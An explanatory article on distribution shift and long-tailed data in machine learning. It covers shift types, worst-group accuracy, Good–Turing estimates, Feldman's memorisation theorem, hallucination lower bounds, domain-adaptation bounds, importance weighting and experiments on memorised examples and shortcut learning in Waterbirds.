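# Distribution shift and the long tail: why machine-learning models fail on rare and unfamiliar inputs

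## What distribution shift and the long tail are

A machine-learning model learns from a sample of past cases, and it tends to make more mistakes on cases that were rare in that sample or absent from it. Passport e-gates, which compare a traveller's face with their passport photo, are an everyday example. Face Equality International, which represents people with facial differences such as burns, birthmarks and craniofacial conditions, surveyed adults with such differences. Of those who had tried the gates, only 27% said the gates always worked, and 12% said they had never worked.

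*Distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution of cases a model was trained on and the distribution of cases it is used on. The *long tail* is the many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of all cases; the few common kinds are the *head*. Either can cause failures without the other, but they often occur together.

Both ideas need a little notation. Write x for an input (a photo, a sentence, a patient's record) and y for the right answer to it. The training distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each pair of input and answer in the process that produced the training data. It factors in two ways:

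P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y∣x) = P(y) × P(x∣y)

Here P(x) is how common each input is, P(y∣x) is how likely each answer is given the input, P(y) is how common each answer is, and P(x∣y) is how common each input is among cases with a given answer. Developers usually assume that the training cases, the test cases and the cases in later use all come independently from the same P(x, y). Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call this the "closed-world assumption". If it holds, accuracy on a held-out test set is a fair estimate of accuracy in use. But according to the MIT lecture *Class Imbalance, Outliers, and Distribution Shift*, some shift is present in nearly every practical application, partly because developers can hardly reproduce the conditions of use in advance.

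A case is *in-distribution* if it comes from the same distribution as the training data and *out-of-distribution* if it comes from a different one. An odd-looking case may still be in-distribution, drawn from the tail of the training distribution.

### Kinds of shift

The standard names for shifts refer to the part of P(x, y) that changes. In the table below, the driving and spam examples come from the MIT lecture, and the football example comes from *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026). The satellite and hospital examples come from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets in which shifts arise naturally.

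| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y∣x) | Developers train a driving model in sunny San Francisco and deploy it in snowy Boston |
| Label shift | P(y) | P(x∣y) | A spam filter learns from mail that is 50% spam, then handles mail that is 90% spam |
| Concept shift | P(y∣x) | P(x), in the pure case | "Which team does Messi play for?" acquired a new right answer in 2023 |
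| Subpopulation shift | The shares of groups that were all present in training | The distribution within each group | African scenes make up more of the satellite images in use than they did in training |
| Domain shift | The source of the data, now one that training did not include | The task, and usually a family resemblance between sources | A tumour detector learns from a few hospitals' slides and then goes to another hospital |

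Terminology varies. Covariate shift also goes by "population drift", label shift by "prior probability shift" or "target shift", and concept shift by "concept drift".

By Bayes' rule, label shift changes the right decision on some messages even though spam looks exactly as it did before. Suppose a message's wording is twice as common in legitimate mail as in spam. If half of all mail is spam, the odds that this message is spam are 1 to 2, or 33%, and the filter should deliver it. If 90% of mail is spam, the odds rise to 9 to 2, or 82%, and the filter should block it. A filter trained on the balanced sample will still deliver it.

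Concept shift is harder to notice. A developer can detect a change in P(x) by comparing incoming inputs with the training inputs, without knowing the right answers. If only P(y∣x) changes, the inputs look the same, and the error shows only after someone collects new answers. Pure cases are hard to find. MIT gives the example of share prices. Companies in the S&P 500 index traded at 8.30 times earnings in 1975 and at about 20 times earnings by 2023, so a model fitted to the earlier data would predict less than half the later price for the same earnings. But earnings also changed over that period, so the inputs shifted too.

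Subpopulation shift and domain shift cut across the other three. Koh and colleagues describe both with a mixture. Suppose the data come from domains numbered d (hospitals, regions, cameras), each with its own distribution P_d. Then

P_train = Σ q_d × P_d

where q_d is the share of domain d in training and the shares sum to 1. The distribution in use is the same kind of sum with different shares. Under subpopulation shift, every domain that occurs in use had some positive share in training. Under domain shift, the new domain's training share was zero. Moving weight between domains can alter P(x), P(y) and P(y∣x) all at once, and the boundary between the two is one of degree, since a hospital that supplied three slides out of a hundred thousand is present in training only in a formal sense.

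Presence in training does not guarantee good performance, either. In the satellite data, where the task is to identify how people use a piece of land, a model reached 55.3% accuracy on images of the Americas and 32.8% on images of Africa, though its training set contained both regions. (All the test images were also more recent than the training images, so a shift over time sits underneath both figures.)

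Real shifts rarely fit a single row of the table. In *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a survey of systems that locate objects in images, Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026) list changes that occur together. Fog alters the inputs, one city has more pedestrians than another, and objects appear at other scales and against other backgrounds. The theoretical paper *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) likewise notes that assuming only covariate shift or only label shift is insufficient for common tasks. The categories are best treated as idealisations, useful because each isolates one way the link between training and use can break.

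### The long tail, and four meanings of "rare"

The usual mathematical model of a long tail is Zipf's law. Rank the kinds of case from the most common to the least common; the law puts the frequency of the kind at rank k in proportion to 1/k. With N kinds in all, the probability of rank k is

p(k) = 1 / (k × H_N), where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

Word frequency is the classic example of a long tail. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, "the" accounts for nearly 7% of the text and "of", the second most common word, for slightly over 3.5%.

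Rare kinds can together make up a large share of the cases a model has to handle. With 10,000 kinds, H_N is about 9.79, so the 100 most common kinds cover 53% of cases. The other 9,900 cover 47%, although each accounts for at most about 0.1%. A developer who collected plenty of examples of only the top 100 kinds would have prepared the model for only about half of the cases it will receive. Image and text datasets tend to have this shape, as *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) points out in a theoretical treatment of rare and atypical examples, though they fit Zipf's exact formula only approximately.

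Researchers in this field use "rare" to describe at least four different things, and a dataset can contain many examples of one and none of another.

A rare class is a label that applies to few inputs. If 0.2% of card transactions are fraudulent, a program that always answers "not fraud" is right 99.8% of the time but detects no fraud.

A rare group within a class consists of examples that have a common label but look unusual. A scarred face still belongs to the class of faces, so counting the examples in each class would not reveal that such faces are rare. Schneier, in *Failures in Face Recognition*, blames the engineers of face-recognition systems for considering only a narrow range of faces. The e-gate survey is consistent with that explanation but cannot test it, because it recorded travellers' experiences and not how the gates were built. Such cases are easy to mistake for bad data.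 Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, complain that research often groups valid but atypical examples with mislabelled or corrupted ones, so that methods meant to suppress noise also discard examples a model needs to treat unusual people fairly.

In a rare combination, each element is common but the elements seldom appear together. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. It has many waterbirds and many land backgrounds, but only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

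Finally, a case may be of a kind that training did not include at all. Hodge and colleagues illustrate how this differs from a rare case with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. The detector may not have learned a rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images, but that sign is within the conditions for which the developer claims the system is safe, whereas a Chinese sign is not. The detector may give the same wrong output for both signs on the road, but only the error on the European sign counts against that claim.

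Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, use Bayes' rule to show how these kinds of rarity turn into errors. They divide an input into core features c, which go with the answer in any setting (the shape of the bird), and attributes a, which need not (the background). The probability of an answer is then a product of three factors:

P(y∣x) = [P(c∣y) / P(c)] × [P(a∣y, c) / P(a∣c)] × P(y)

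If a class is rare in training, the last factor is small, and the model is biased towards common classes. Rare groups and rare combinations affect the middle factor. In Waterbirds, a land background nearly always accompanies a landbird, so it shifts the prediction towards "landbird" whatever the bird looks like. If an attribute never occurred in training, there are no data to estimate the middle factor, and the model can succeed only if it has learned the core features well.

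### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

None of this requires a shift. A model can fail on the tail of the very distribution it learned from, and the ordinary way of training gives it little incentive not to. *Average-loss training*, which statisticians call empirical risk minimisation, picks the model parameters θ that minimise

(1/n) × Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

where the sum runs over the n training cases and the loss ℓ measures how wrong the model is on each. Every case carries the same weight, so a group that supplies 1% of the cases contributes 1% of the weight in the average. *Worst-group accuracy* is the natural complement: divide the test cases into predefined groups, measure accuracy in each, and report the lowest. Its weakness is the word "predefined", since somebody has to think of the group first.

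Average and worst-group accuracy can differ widely even without distribution shift. Sagawa and colleagues trained standard neural networks to minimize average loss, then computed average accuracy for test data with the same mix of groups as the training data. Average accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds, while worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The figures were 94.8% and 41.1% for identifying hair colour in photos of celebrities, and 82.5% and 65.7% for judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another.

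Even in the worst group, the networks classified at least 99.9% of the training cases correctly, but they still failed on new cases from that group. They had fitted the few examples without learning from them what distinguishes a waterbird, and they relied on the background as a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. When something stops a network from fitting every case, it can also fail on the small groups during training. With a strong penalty on large parameters, accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group fell to 35.7% on the training images.

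A single overall figure is therefore a poor measure of performance on the tail. *Facial Differences and Biometric Identity Check Barriers* (Che, 2026) describes a face-checking product from iProov that earned a certificate in 2024 with a laboratory false rejection rate of 0.14%. The certificate gives no separate results for people with facial differences. If they made up one in a thousand of the people tested, the product could have rejected all of them and still had an overall rate of 0.14%, though nothing suggests that it did.

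Shift enters when the mix changes. Suppose that 95% of inputs are common and a model handles them at 99% accuracy, while 5% are rare and it handles them at 60%. Its average accuracy is

0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 60% = 97.05%

Now let the rare share rise to 20%, as it might when a service expands to a new group of customers. The average becomes

0.80 × 99% + 0.20 × 60% = 91.2%

The model and its accuracy on each group have not changed, but its error rate has risen from 2.95% to 8.8%, almost three times as high. Worst-group accuracy was 60% throughout, so measuring it beforehand would have revealed the weakness. Shift plausibly does much of its damage this way, by making cases that the model always handled badly more common. Overall accuracy alone is not enough to confirm this, though, because it would also have been 91.2% if the rare share had stayed at 5% and accuracy on common inputs had dropped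 to 92.8%.

Distribution shift does not always reduce a model's performance. Koh and colleagues chose their ten datasets because performance dropped substantially in each. They left out others, including product reviews across categories and street scenes across locations, where the shift made no appreciable difference. Their collection can therefore show how large a drop may be, but it cannot be used to estimate how often shifts cause one.

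Rare inputs do not always make a model fail either. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested AI weather models that forecast a range of outcomes with probabilities. These models beat the leading physics-based forecasts even on record-breaking heat, in every region and at every lead time considered. Earlier studies had found the opposite, and Wessel and colleagues attribute many of those results to comparisons of single-value forecasts designed to estimate different quantities. The comparison with physics-based forecasts does not show how much worse the AI models do on record days than on ordinary ones.

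Researchers use several methods to study why and when such failures happen. Theorists prove what a learner can do with few examples, under assumptions that real data may not meet. Experimenters control what goes into a training set to isolate causes, but this usually requires working with small models. Others compare many trained models on shifted test sets, count how often a fact occurs in training data, or give frontier models unfamiliar tasks. These studies examine systems closer to the ones people use but provide weaker evidence about causes. Some researchers apply the explanations by testing remedies and forecasting rare failures. Records of deployed systems, such as robotaxis and hospital software, show the real consequences of failures, but only those that somebody noticed and reported.

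## What theory says about learning from rare cases

Suppose a developer has collected 10,000 training cases and wants to know how often the model will meet a kind of case that is not among them. The training data are enough for an estimate. A *singleton* is a kind of case that appears exactly once in them. Alan Turing devised the estimate and I. J. Good published it in 1953:

probability that the next case is of an unseen kind ≈ (number of singletons) / n

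where n is the number of cases in the sample. With 1,700 singletons in 10,000 cases, the Good–Turing estimate is 17%, or about one future case in six.

This works because a case removed at random from the sample is a fair stand-in for the next one to arrive. Its kind is missing from the other 9,999 cases exactly when it is a singleton, which happens 1,700 times in 10,000. More generally, a kind with frequency α appears exactly once in n draws with probability nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so the expected number of singletons divided by n is the sum of α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ over all kinds. The expected probability of meeting an unseen kind is the sum of α(1 − α)ⁿ, which differs from the first sum by at most 1/n.

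The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives a margin of error for the estimate. For 10,000 cases, the margin is about 6 percentage points either way at 99% confidence, so the true figure in the example lies between roughly 11% and 23%. The developer does not need to know how many kinds exist or how common each one is. But the estimate covers only the total probability of unseen kinds and does not identify them. A model may handle some of them well because they resemble kinds it has learned.

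### Why a model may need to memorise singletons

Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* considers data in which such resemblance helps little. The data are a mixture of N subpopulations, such as birds photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. All cases in a subpopulation have the same label. The subpopulations' frequencies come from a long-tailed list, but the learning algorithm does not know which subpopulation has which frequency. For many subpopulations, it also cannot work out the label without seeing at least one example.

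Feldman then defines what it means to memorise a label. For training case i, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ,

mem(i) = Pr[a model trained on all the data predicts yᵢ] − Pr[a model trained on all the data except case i predicts yᵢ]

The probabilities are taken over the randomness in training. If models get a photo right 95% of the time when it is in the training set and 10% when it is not, the photo's memorisation score is 0.85. The definition concerns only the label, so a model can memorise in this sense without storing the photo. The average score over the training set equals the expected gap between accuracy on training cases and on new ones.

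The theorem sets a price on failing to fit singletons:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong)

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here E is an average over the possible frequencies α. The ratio τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once in n cases. Mislabeling a subpopulation with frequency α adds α to a model's error rate. Since the algorithm's only information about α is that the subpopulation appeared once, the expected addition is τ₁. The full theorem has similar terms for subpopulations that appear twice, three times and so on.

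Only some singletons are worth memorising, and the algorithm cannot tell which. In one of Feldman's examples, where n is 10,000, half of all cases come from 5,000 subpopulations with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 each. The other half come from 50 million subpopulations with a frequency of 1 in 100 million each. A sample of 10,000 will contain about 1,840 singletons from the first group and about 5,000 from the second. Memorising the 1,840 labels gives the model the right answer on about 18% of future cases. Memorising the 5,000 gives it the right answer on only about 0.005%, because those subpopulations will hardly ever appear again. If the frequencies were available, the algorithm could skip the 5,000 outliers with almost no loss of accuracy. With only the sample, it has a single example of each subpopulation, so it must memorise all 6,840 or lose the useful ones. If there are two equally likely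 labels and it guesses on every singleton, its error rate rises by about 9 percentage points.

Feldman also works out the cost for a Zipf distribution with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training cases. Each singleton that the model fails to fit costs at least about 0.47/n in expected error, about five times the frequency of the rarest subpopulation (0.09/n). About 17% of the training cases are singletons. With ten equally common labels, an algorithm that does not fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimum, which is itself about 15%. (Multiplying 17% by 0.47 gives 8%, but a guess among ten labels is right one time in ten.)

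How much error a model adds by not fitting singletons depends on how much of the distribution has frequencies close to 1/n. If every subpopulation is either much more common or much rarer than that, ignoring the singletons adds almost no error, even if there are many of them. Even when some cases are mislabelled, fitting a singleton is the best policy as long as its label is more likely to be right than any other label. As that margin of confidence narrows, not fitting the singleton adds proportionally less error.

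Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of research on memorisation, note that mislabelled cases and useful examples of rare groups are statistically indistinguishable during training. This makes datasets hard to clean. Li and colleagues complain that research lumps the two together, which is a fair reason for further work, but no algorithm could separate them using only one example and its label. It would need outside information, such as a second opinion on the label.

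A further condition matters more in practice. No two photographs are identical, so fitting one helps only if the model then gives the same label to other members of its subpopulation. Feldman calls this coupling and scales the cost by its strength. Feldman proves that coupling holds for some nearest-neighbour methods and, in high dimensions, some linear classifiers, but argues only that it is likely for deep networks. The Waterbirds networks, which fitted their rare training images but failed on many new ones, are a warning here: their coupling was weak for the group that needed it most. The theorem shows that fitting singletons can be necessary, and nothing in it makes fitting them sufficient. (Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later looked for the predicted effect in image datasets.)

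### What limits on memorisation cost

Developers often limit memorisation, on purpose or as a side effect. Compression shrinks a trained network, which can leave it less room to memorise individual cases. Differential privacy guarantees that changing one training record will change the probability of any outcome by no more than a set factor, apart from a small allowance. An algorithm with a strong guarantee cannot memorise individual labels.

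Feldman calculated the cost of capping every memorisation score at ½, for ten labels and Zipf frequencies:

| Subpopulations | Training cases | Lowest achievable error | Extra error from the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

A differential-privacy guarantee with a factor of 6 has the same effect as this cap. A model trained without the case has a 1 in 10 chance of predicting its label correctly, and under the guarantee, training on the case can raise that chance to at most 6 in 10.

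The first two rows could represent two groups of people in one dataset of 60,000. The smaller group, with 10,000 cases, loses more than twice as much accuracy under the same cap. The third row shows that a group with as many cases but more varied ones also loses more. The cap treats every record alike but still harms some groups more than others. Developers could offset this by relaxing the cap for the smaller group, but that would weaken its members' privacy.

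Some real gaps are larger than those in the table. Feldman cites work in which a model reached 82.7% accuracy on images of house numbers with privacy protection and 92.8% without it. Better methods may close part of such a gap, but by the theorem, some of it will remain if the data have a long tail and the rare labels are hard to predict.

### Combining rare features

Feldman's theorem concerns new cases from subpopulations that were in the training data. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, study new cases that combine rare features never seen together in training.

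One theoretical analysis uses a linear model in which each example is like a restaurant bill. The total is the sum of the prices of a few dishes, plus random noise with variance σ². Popular dishes appear on many bills, so the algorithm can work out their prices. A rare dish may appear on only one bill. If everything else on that bill is popular, the algorithm can subtract the known prices, which leaves the price of the rare dish plus the noise. Once it has estimated the prices of two rare dishes this way, it can predict their total even if nobody has ordered them together.

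Zhou and colleagues prove that this works under certain conditions, chiefly that frequencies fall off fast enough for most training cases to contain at most one rare feature. When a test case contains t features that each appeared once in training, the expected squared error is at most about σ²t. The errors add up because each memorised feature brings its own noise. With no noise, the error approaches zero as the training set grows.

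The result depends on two favourable assumptions that many real problems don't meet. First, a linear model adds up features by design, whereas a neural network has to learn to do so. In the team's experiments with sums of handwritten digits, this worked with only some network designs. Second, the features are assumed to occur independently, unlike the birds and backgrounds in Waterbirds. Memorising rare parts therefore helps with new combinations when the model can keep the parts separate.

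### Facts that appear once or never

Birthdays are an extreme case of labels without a pattern, because knowing a thousand people's birthdays does not help predict the next person's. Kalai and colleagues use this lack of pattern to derive a lower bound on how often a *base model* produces plausible falsehoods, or hallucinations. A base model is a language model that has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

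They begin with an easier task than writing, which is judging whether a statement is valid. Half the test statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random errors. Any language model can serve as the judge: it accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

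where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training distribution. For a fact that was absent from training, the judge can do no better than toss a coin. The right answer could just as well have been picked at random after training ended. Twice one half is one, so the error rate in writing is at least roughly the total probability of unseen facts. By the Good–Turing estimate, that is the singleton rate s, the number of singletons divided by n. The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

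error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln n)/√n − δ

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, or 364 for a birthday.

If 20% of the birthday statements in training concern someone whose birthday appears only once, the model should get about 20% of birthdays wrong, provided that people come up in questions as often as they do in training. The correction terms reduce this figure, especially when there are few training statements. If δ is zero, the lower bound on the error rate is 18% with 100 million statements and about 8% with a million. With 10,000 statements, the third term alone is about 0.9, so the bound is negative and uninformative.

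In this argument, the model's errors are on facts it never saw. The singletons are used only to estimate how many such facts there are, and a model could memorise every singleton. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated algorithm that memorises all the facts it has seen and guesses at random on the rest. Its error rate is close to s, so no general lower bound for calibrated models can be much higher than s. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had reached a similar conclusion in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not cover questions or answers of "I don't know".

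The theorem assumes that each question has one right answer and one way to write it, and that the answer is picked at random, independently of the others. It also assumes that the training data contain no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucination if the data contain errors or if a fact can be phrased in several ways.

The bound doesn't explain some familiar mistakes. Country capitals appear many times in training, so their singleton rate is zero and the bound is uninformative, which is consistent with models rarely getting them wrong. References to books and articles also tend to appear repeatedly, yet language models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself may be the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. So a high singleton rate is enough to cause errors, but models can also make them when the rate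 is low.

A model can avoid giving a false answer by declining to answer, though the user still does not get the fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know". This system never hallucinates, but it does not contradict the theorem, because it is so badly calibrated that δ is large and the lower bound disappears. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, also says in an article for general readers that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. In simulations for *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns halved hallucination in some cases by deliberately making a model less calibrated.

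### A bound for distribution shift

All of these results assume that new cases come from the training distribution, apart from the new combinations that Zhou and colleagues consider. For a model that moves to a different distribution, the classic result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, a set of course slides, gives a version that is easy to take apart. With high probability,

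error in use ≤ A + B + C + D

- A is the lowest error that any model in the chosen class can achieve on the training distribution. If no model in the class can do the original task, nothing guarantees that one will do the new task.
- B is the cost of learning from a finite sample. It is proportional to √(V/n), where V is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. More flexible classes need more data.
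- C is how much the right answers differ between the two settings, averaged over the training inputs. This is the price of concept shift, and collecting more training data does not reduce it.
- D is the total variation distance between the two input distributions, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of inputs. This is the price of covariate shift.

This bound can be loose, as in the earlier example of a service whose rare inputs rise from 5% to 20%. The model's error on the training mix is 2.95%. The right answers do not change, so C is zero. The distance D is 0.15, because 15% of the probability has moved from common inputs to rare ones. The bound therefore allows an error of up to about 18% in use, while the actual error is 8.8%. The bound is higher because it has to cover the worst case, in which the model is always right on the inputs that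 became less common and always wrong on those that replaced them.

Under domain shift the bound can become useless. If two hospitals' scanners leave different traces in every image, the two sets of images do not overlap, so D equals 1 and the bound allows an error rate of 100%, even if the traces have no effect on the model. Ben-David and colleagues addressed this with a narrower distance, which counts only differences that models in the class can detect and which developers can estimate from unlabelled samples. But C still depends on the right answers in the new setting, so developers cannot estimate it from unlabelled images, however many they have.

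This is an upper bound, unlike the lower bounds that Feldman and Kalai proved, which no algorithm that meets their conditions can beat. A large value gives no assurance that the model will do well, but it isn't evidence that the model will fail.

### Importance weights

If a developer knows how the inputs will change, the natural correction is to count each training case in proportion to how much more common it will be in use. The *importance weight* of an input x is

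w(x) = p_test(x) / p_train(x)

where p_test and p_train are its probabilities in use and in training. Multiplying each loss by its weight turns the training average into the average in use:

Σ p_train(x) × w(x) × ℓ(x) = Σ p_test(x) × ℓ(x)

In the example above, the weight is 0.20/0.05 = 4 for rare inputs and 0.80/0.95 ≈ 0.84 for common ones. The weighted error is 0.05 × 4 × 40% + 0.95 × 0.84 × 1%, or 8.8%, which equals the error in use. The developer can calculate it before the shift happens.

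Unequal weights make the estimate less precise, because a few cases now carry much of the total. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

With equal weights, n_eff equals n. In the example, 10,000 training cases have an effective size of about 6,800, which is a tolerable loss. If the rare kind instead made up 0.1% of training and will make up 50% of use, the sample contains about 10 rare cases with a weight of 500 each. The effective size is then about 40, so the weighted average over all 10,000 cases is roughly as uncertain as an unweighted average over 40.

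Weighting fails altogether when an input that can occur in use has zero probability in training. Its weight would require dividing by zero, and there is no training case to apply the weight to. Suppose that 20% of inputs in use are of a kind training never included, and that the model's weighted error on the other 80% is 3%. Its overall error could then be anything from 2.4% to 22.4%, and no choice of weights will narrow the range. Much the same happens when a kind is possible in training but missing from the sample by chance. In the opening example, such kinds make up about 17% of future cases. Weighting also requires the right answers to be the same in training and in use, an assumption Mohri makes in the slides for *Advanced Machine Learning* when defining the problem of correcting a biased sample.

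The weights given to training cases can also lose their effect. A network that fits every training case exactly has zero loss whatever the weights are, so the same networks minimize the weighted and unweighted losses. Experiments are needed to find out whether reweighting still helps in practice.

### Assumptions that real systems may violate

The Good–Turing estimate, and the hallucination bound that depends on it, treat training cases as independent draws. Web text isn't independent, because sites copy one another. If twenty sites copy a birthday from one obituary, the birthday stops being a singleton, even though the copies add no new evidence. If the developer then removes duplicates, it becomes a singleton again. The singleton rate therefore depends partly on how the developer cleaned the data.

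It is also hard to decide which photographs belong to the same subpopulation. Feldman points out that subpopulations need not match categories that people would recognise, since they depend on how the algorithm represents its inputs. A developer's list of rare groups may therefore omit those that affect the model's accuracy. Feldman's results also assume that the labels of rare examples are hard to predict from the rest of the data. A network already trained on a much larger collection may recognise a subpopulation that the new dataset barely contains, and ignoring singletons would then increase its error by less.

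The hallucination bound applies to a model whose answers depend only on its training sample. An assistant that searches the web can find a birthday it never saw in training. Later training can also teach it to abstain, and the bound's assumption of calibration then no longer holds. The error rate could instead exceed the singleton rate if users ask about obscure people more often than the training text mentions them.

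The domain-shift bound is hard to apply to modern networks because of their size. Feldman cites experiments in which standard networks reached over 90% training accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, after researchers had replaced the labels with random ones. Models that flexible have such a large Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension that term B alone can make the bound too loose to guarantee anything, even without a shift. Importance weights avoid that term when a developer is only estimating a finished model's error on held-out cases, but the developer has to know the distribution in use and trust that the right answers have not changed. Checking whether the answers have changed requires labelled cases from the new setting, and there may be very few cases of a rare kind to label.

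## Experiments that control what a model is trained on

Theory predicts that a model will lose accuracy on rare cases when its training data lack examples of them. The most direct test is to remove some examples, retrain the model with everything else unchanged, and see what it now gets wrong.

Rare inputs are often hard for other reasons too, so a model's failure on them doesn't show that a lack of similar training examples is the cause. A photo of a bee half hidden behind a leaf is unusual, for example, but it also shows less of the bee. Experimenters can separate these explanations by training some models with a similar photo and others without it. The test photo is equally hard in both cases, so if only the models trained with the similar photo recognise it, the others must have failed because they lacked that example. Removing examples also shrinks the training set, so experimenters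 need a comparison set with the same number of examples removed at random. They should also train several models on each version of the training set, because training involves chance. This takes a lot of computing, so most such experiments use small models.

### Removing memorised examples

Feldman's theorem implies that a model needs to memorise some labels to be accurate on long-tailed data. Feldman and Zhang tested this in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), using image datasets including ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes.

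They first had to estimate each image's memorisation score, which compares models trained with and without that image. Removing one image at a time would have taken millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 for CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the images. Any one ImageNet photo was then in the training set of about 1,400 networks and absent from about 600, so comparing the two sets of networks gave a score for every photo at once. The same networks also gave the influence of each training image i on each test image j:

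infl(i, j) = Pr[a model trained with i gets j right] − Pr[a model trained without i gets j right]

About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. The difference is small, but removing the memorised images hurt accuracy more even though they included mislabelled ones, which a developer might have expected to do harm. Feldman and Zhang think random images matter less because most of them are easy, so the network would have labelled them correctly without training on them.

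A second removal experiment, on CIFAR-100, shows which test images depend on memorised training images. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 points. They found 1,015 pairs, involving 888 of the 10,000 test images. For 774 of these test images, only one training image had an effect that large. They then removed the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, and trained new networks. Average accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 test images it fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for 2.4 points of the overall drop.

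Accuracy on those 888 images was bound to fall, because Feldman and Zhang had chosen the pairs for their effect on them. Accuracy on the other 9,112 hardly changed, which is more informative. Each memorised image helped the model classify one or two similar images and did almost nothing for the rest, much as the theorem assumes for rare subpopulations.

When the influence exceeded 0.4, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or photos from the same session, which are especially common in CIFAR-100. More than 80% of the pairs had an influence below 0.4, and most of those showed similar subjects in unrelated photos. Duplicates therefore don't explain the whole effect, but they probably make memorisation look more useful than it would be on new photographs.

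Feldman and Zhang also tried a method that needed less computation: they trained one network on all the CIFAR-100 images, kept its internal features and retrained only its last layer. With this method, 38 training images had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks, because most of the memorisation had already happened in the earlier layers.

The pattern extends to text. In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, Zheng and Jiang (2022) used a mathematical approximation to score how strongly training examples were memorised. They studied three tasks, which were judging sentiment, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions by topic. On all three, removing the most memorised examples lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. The most memorised sentences often had wording that suggested the wrong label.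 Among negative sentences in the sentiment data, positive phrases made up 23% of the phrases on average, but 36% in the most memorised tenth. One such sentence follows praise for two actors' performances with a complaint that they lack depth.

### Shortcuts and missing counterexamples

A model can also fail on a rare combination because the common cases have taught it the wrong rule. When Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, which gives roughly these numbers of training images:

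| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,060 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 180 | 3,500 |

A rule that looks only at the background is right on 95% of these images. A small calculation shows why average-loss training finds that rule first. Suppose a model gives each picture the score

s = u × a + v × c

where a is +1 for water and −1 for land, c is a signal from the bird's shape, and training adjusts the weights u and v, starting from zero. The right answer y is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. Shape always agrees with the right answer, but its signal is faint, say c = 0.1y, because a bird's outline changes with its pose while the background fills most of the picture. The usual loss for such a model is ln(1 + e^(−ys)).

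At the start of training, the average loss falls by 0.45 per unit of u, the weight on the background, and by 0.05 per unit of v, the weight on the bird's shape, so u grows nine times as fast. With v still near zero, u levels off at about 2.9. By then the average loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.20. Its slope in v is less than a fifth of what it was, because the shortcut has removed most of the error that would have pushed the model to learn the bird's shape. This tendency to learn easily extracted features first, even when a harder feature is more reliable, is called *simplicity bias*.

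About 240 training images still contradict the background rule, but a network can memorize that few without learning what waterbirds look like.

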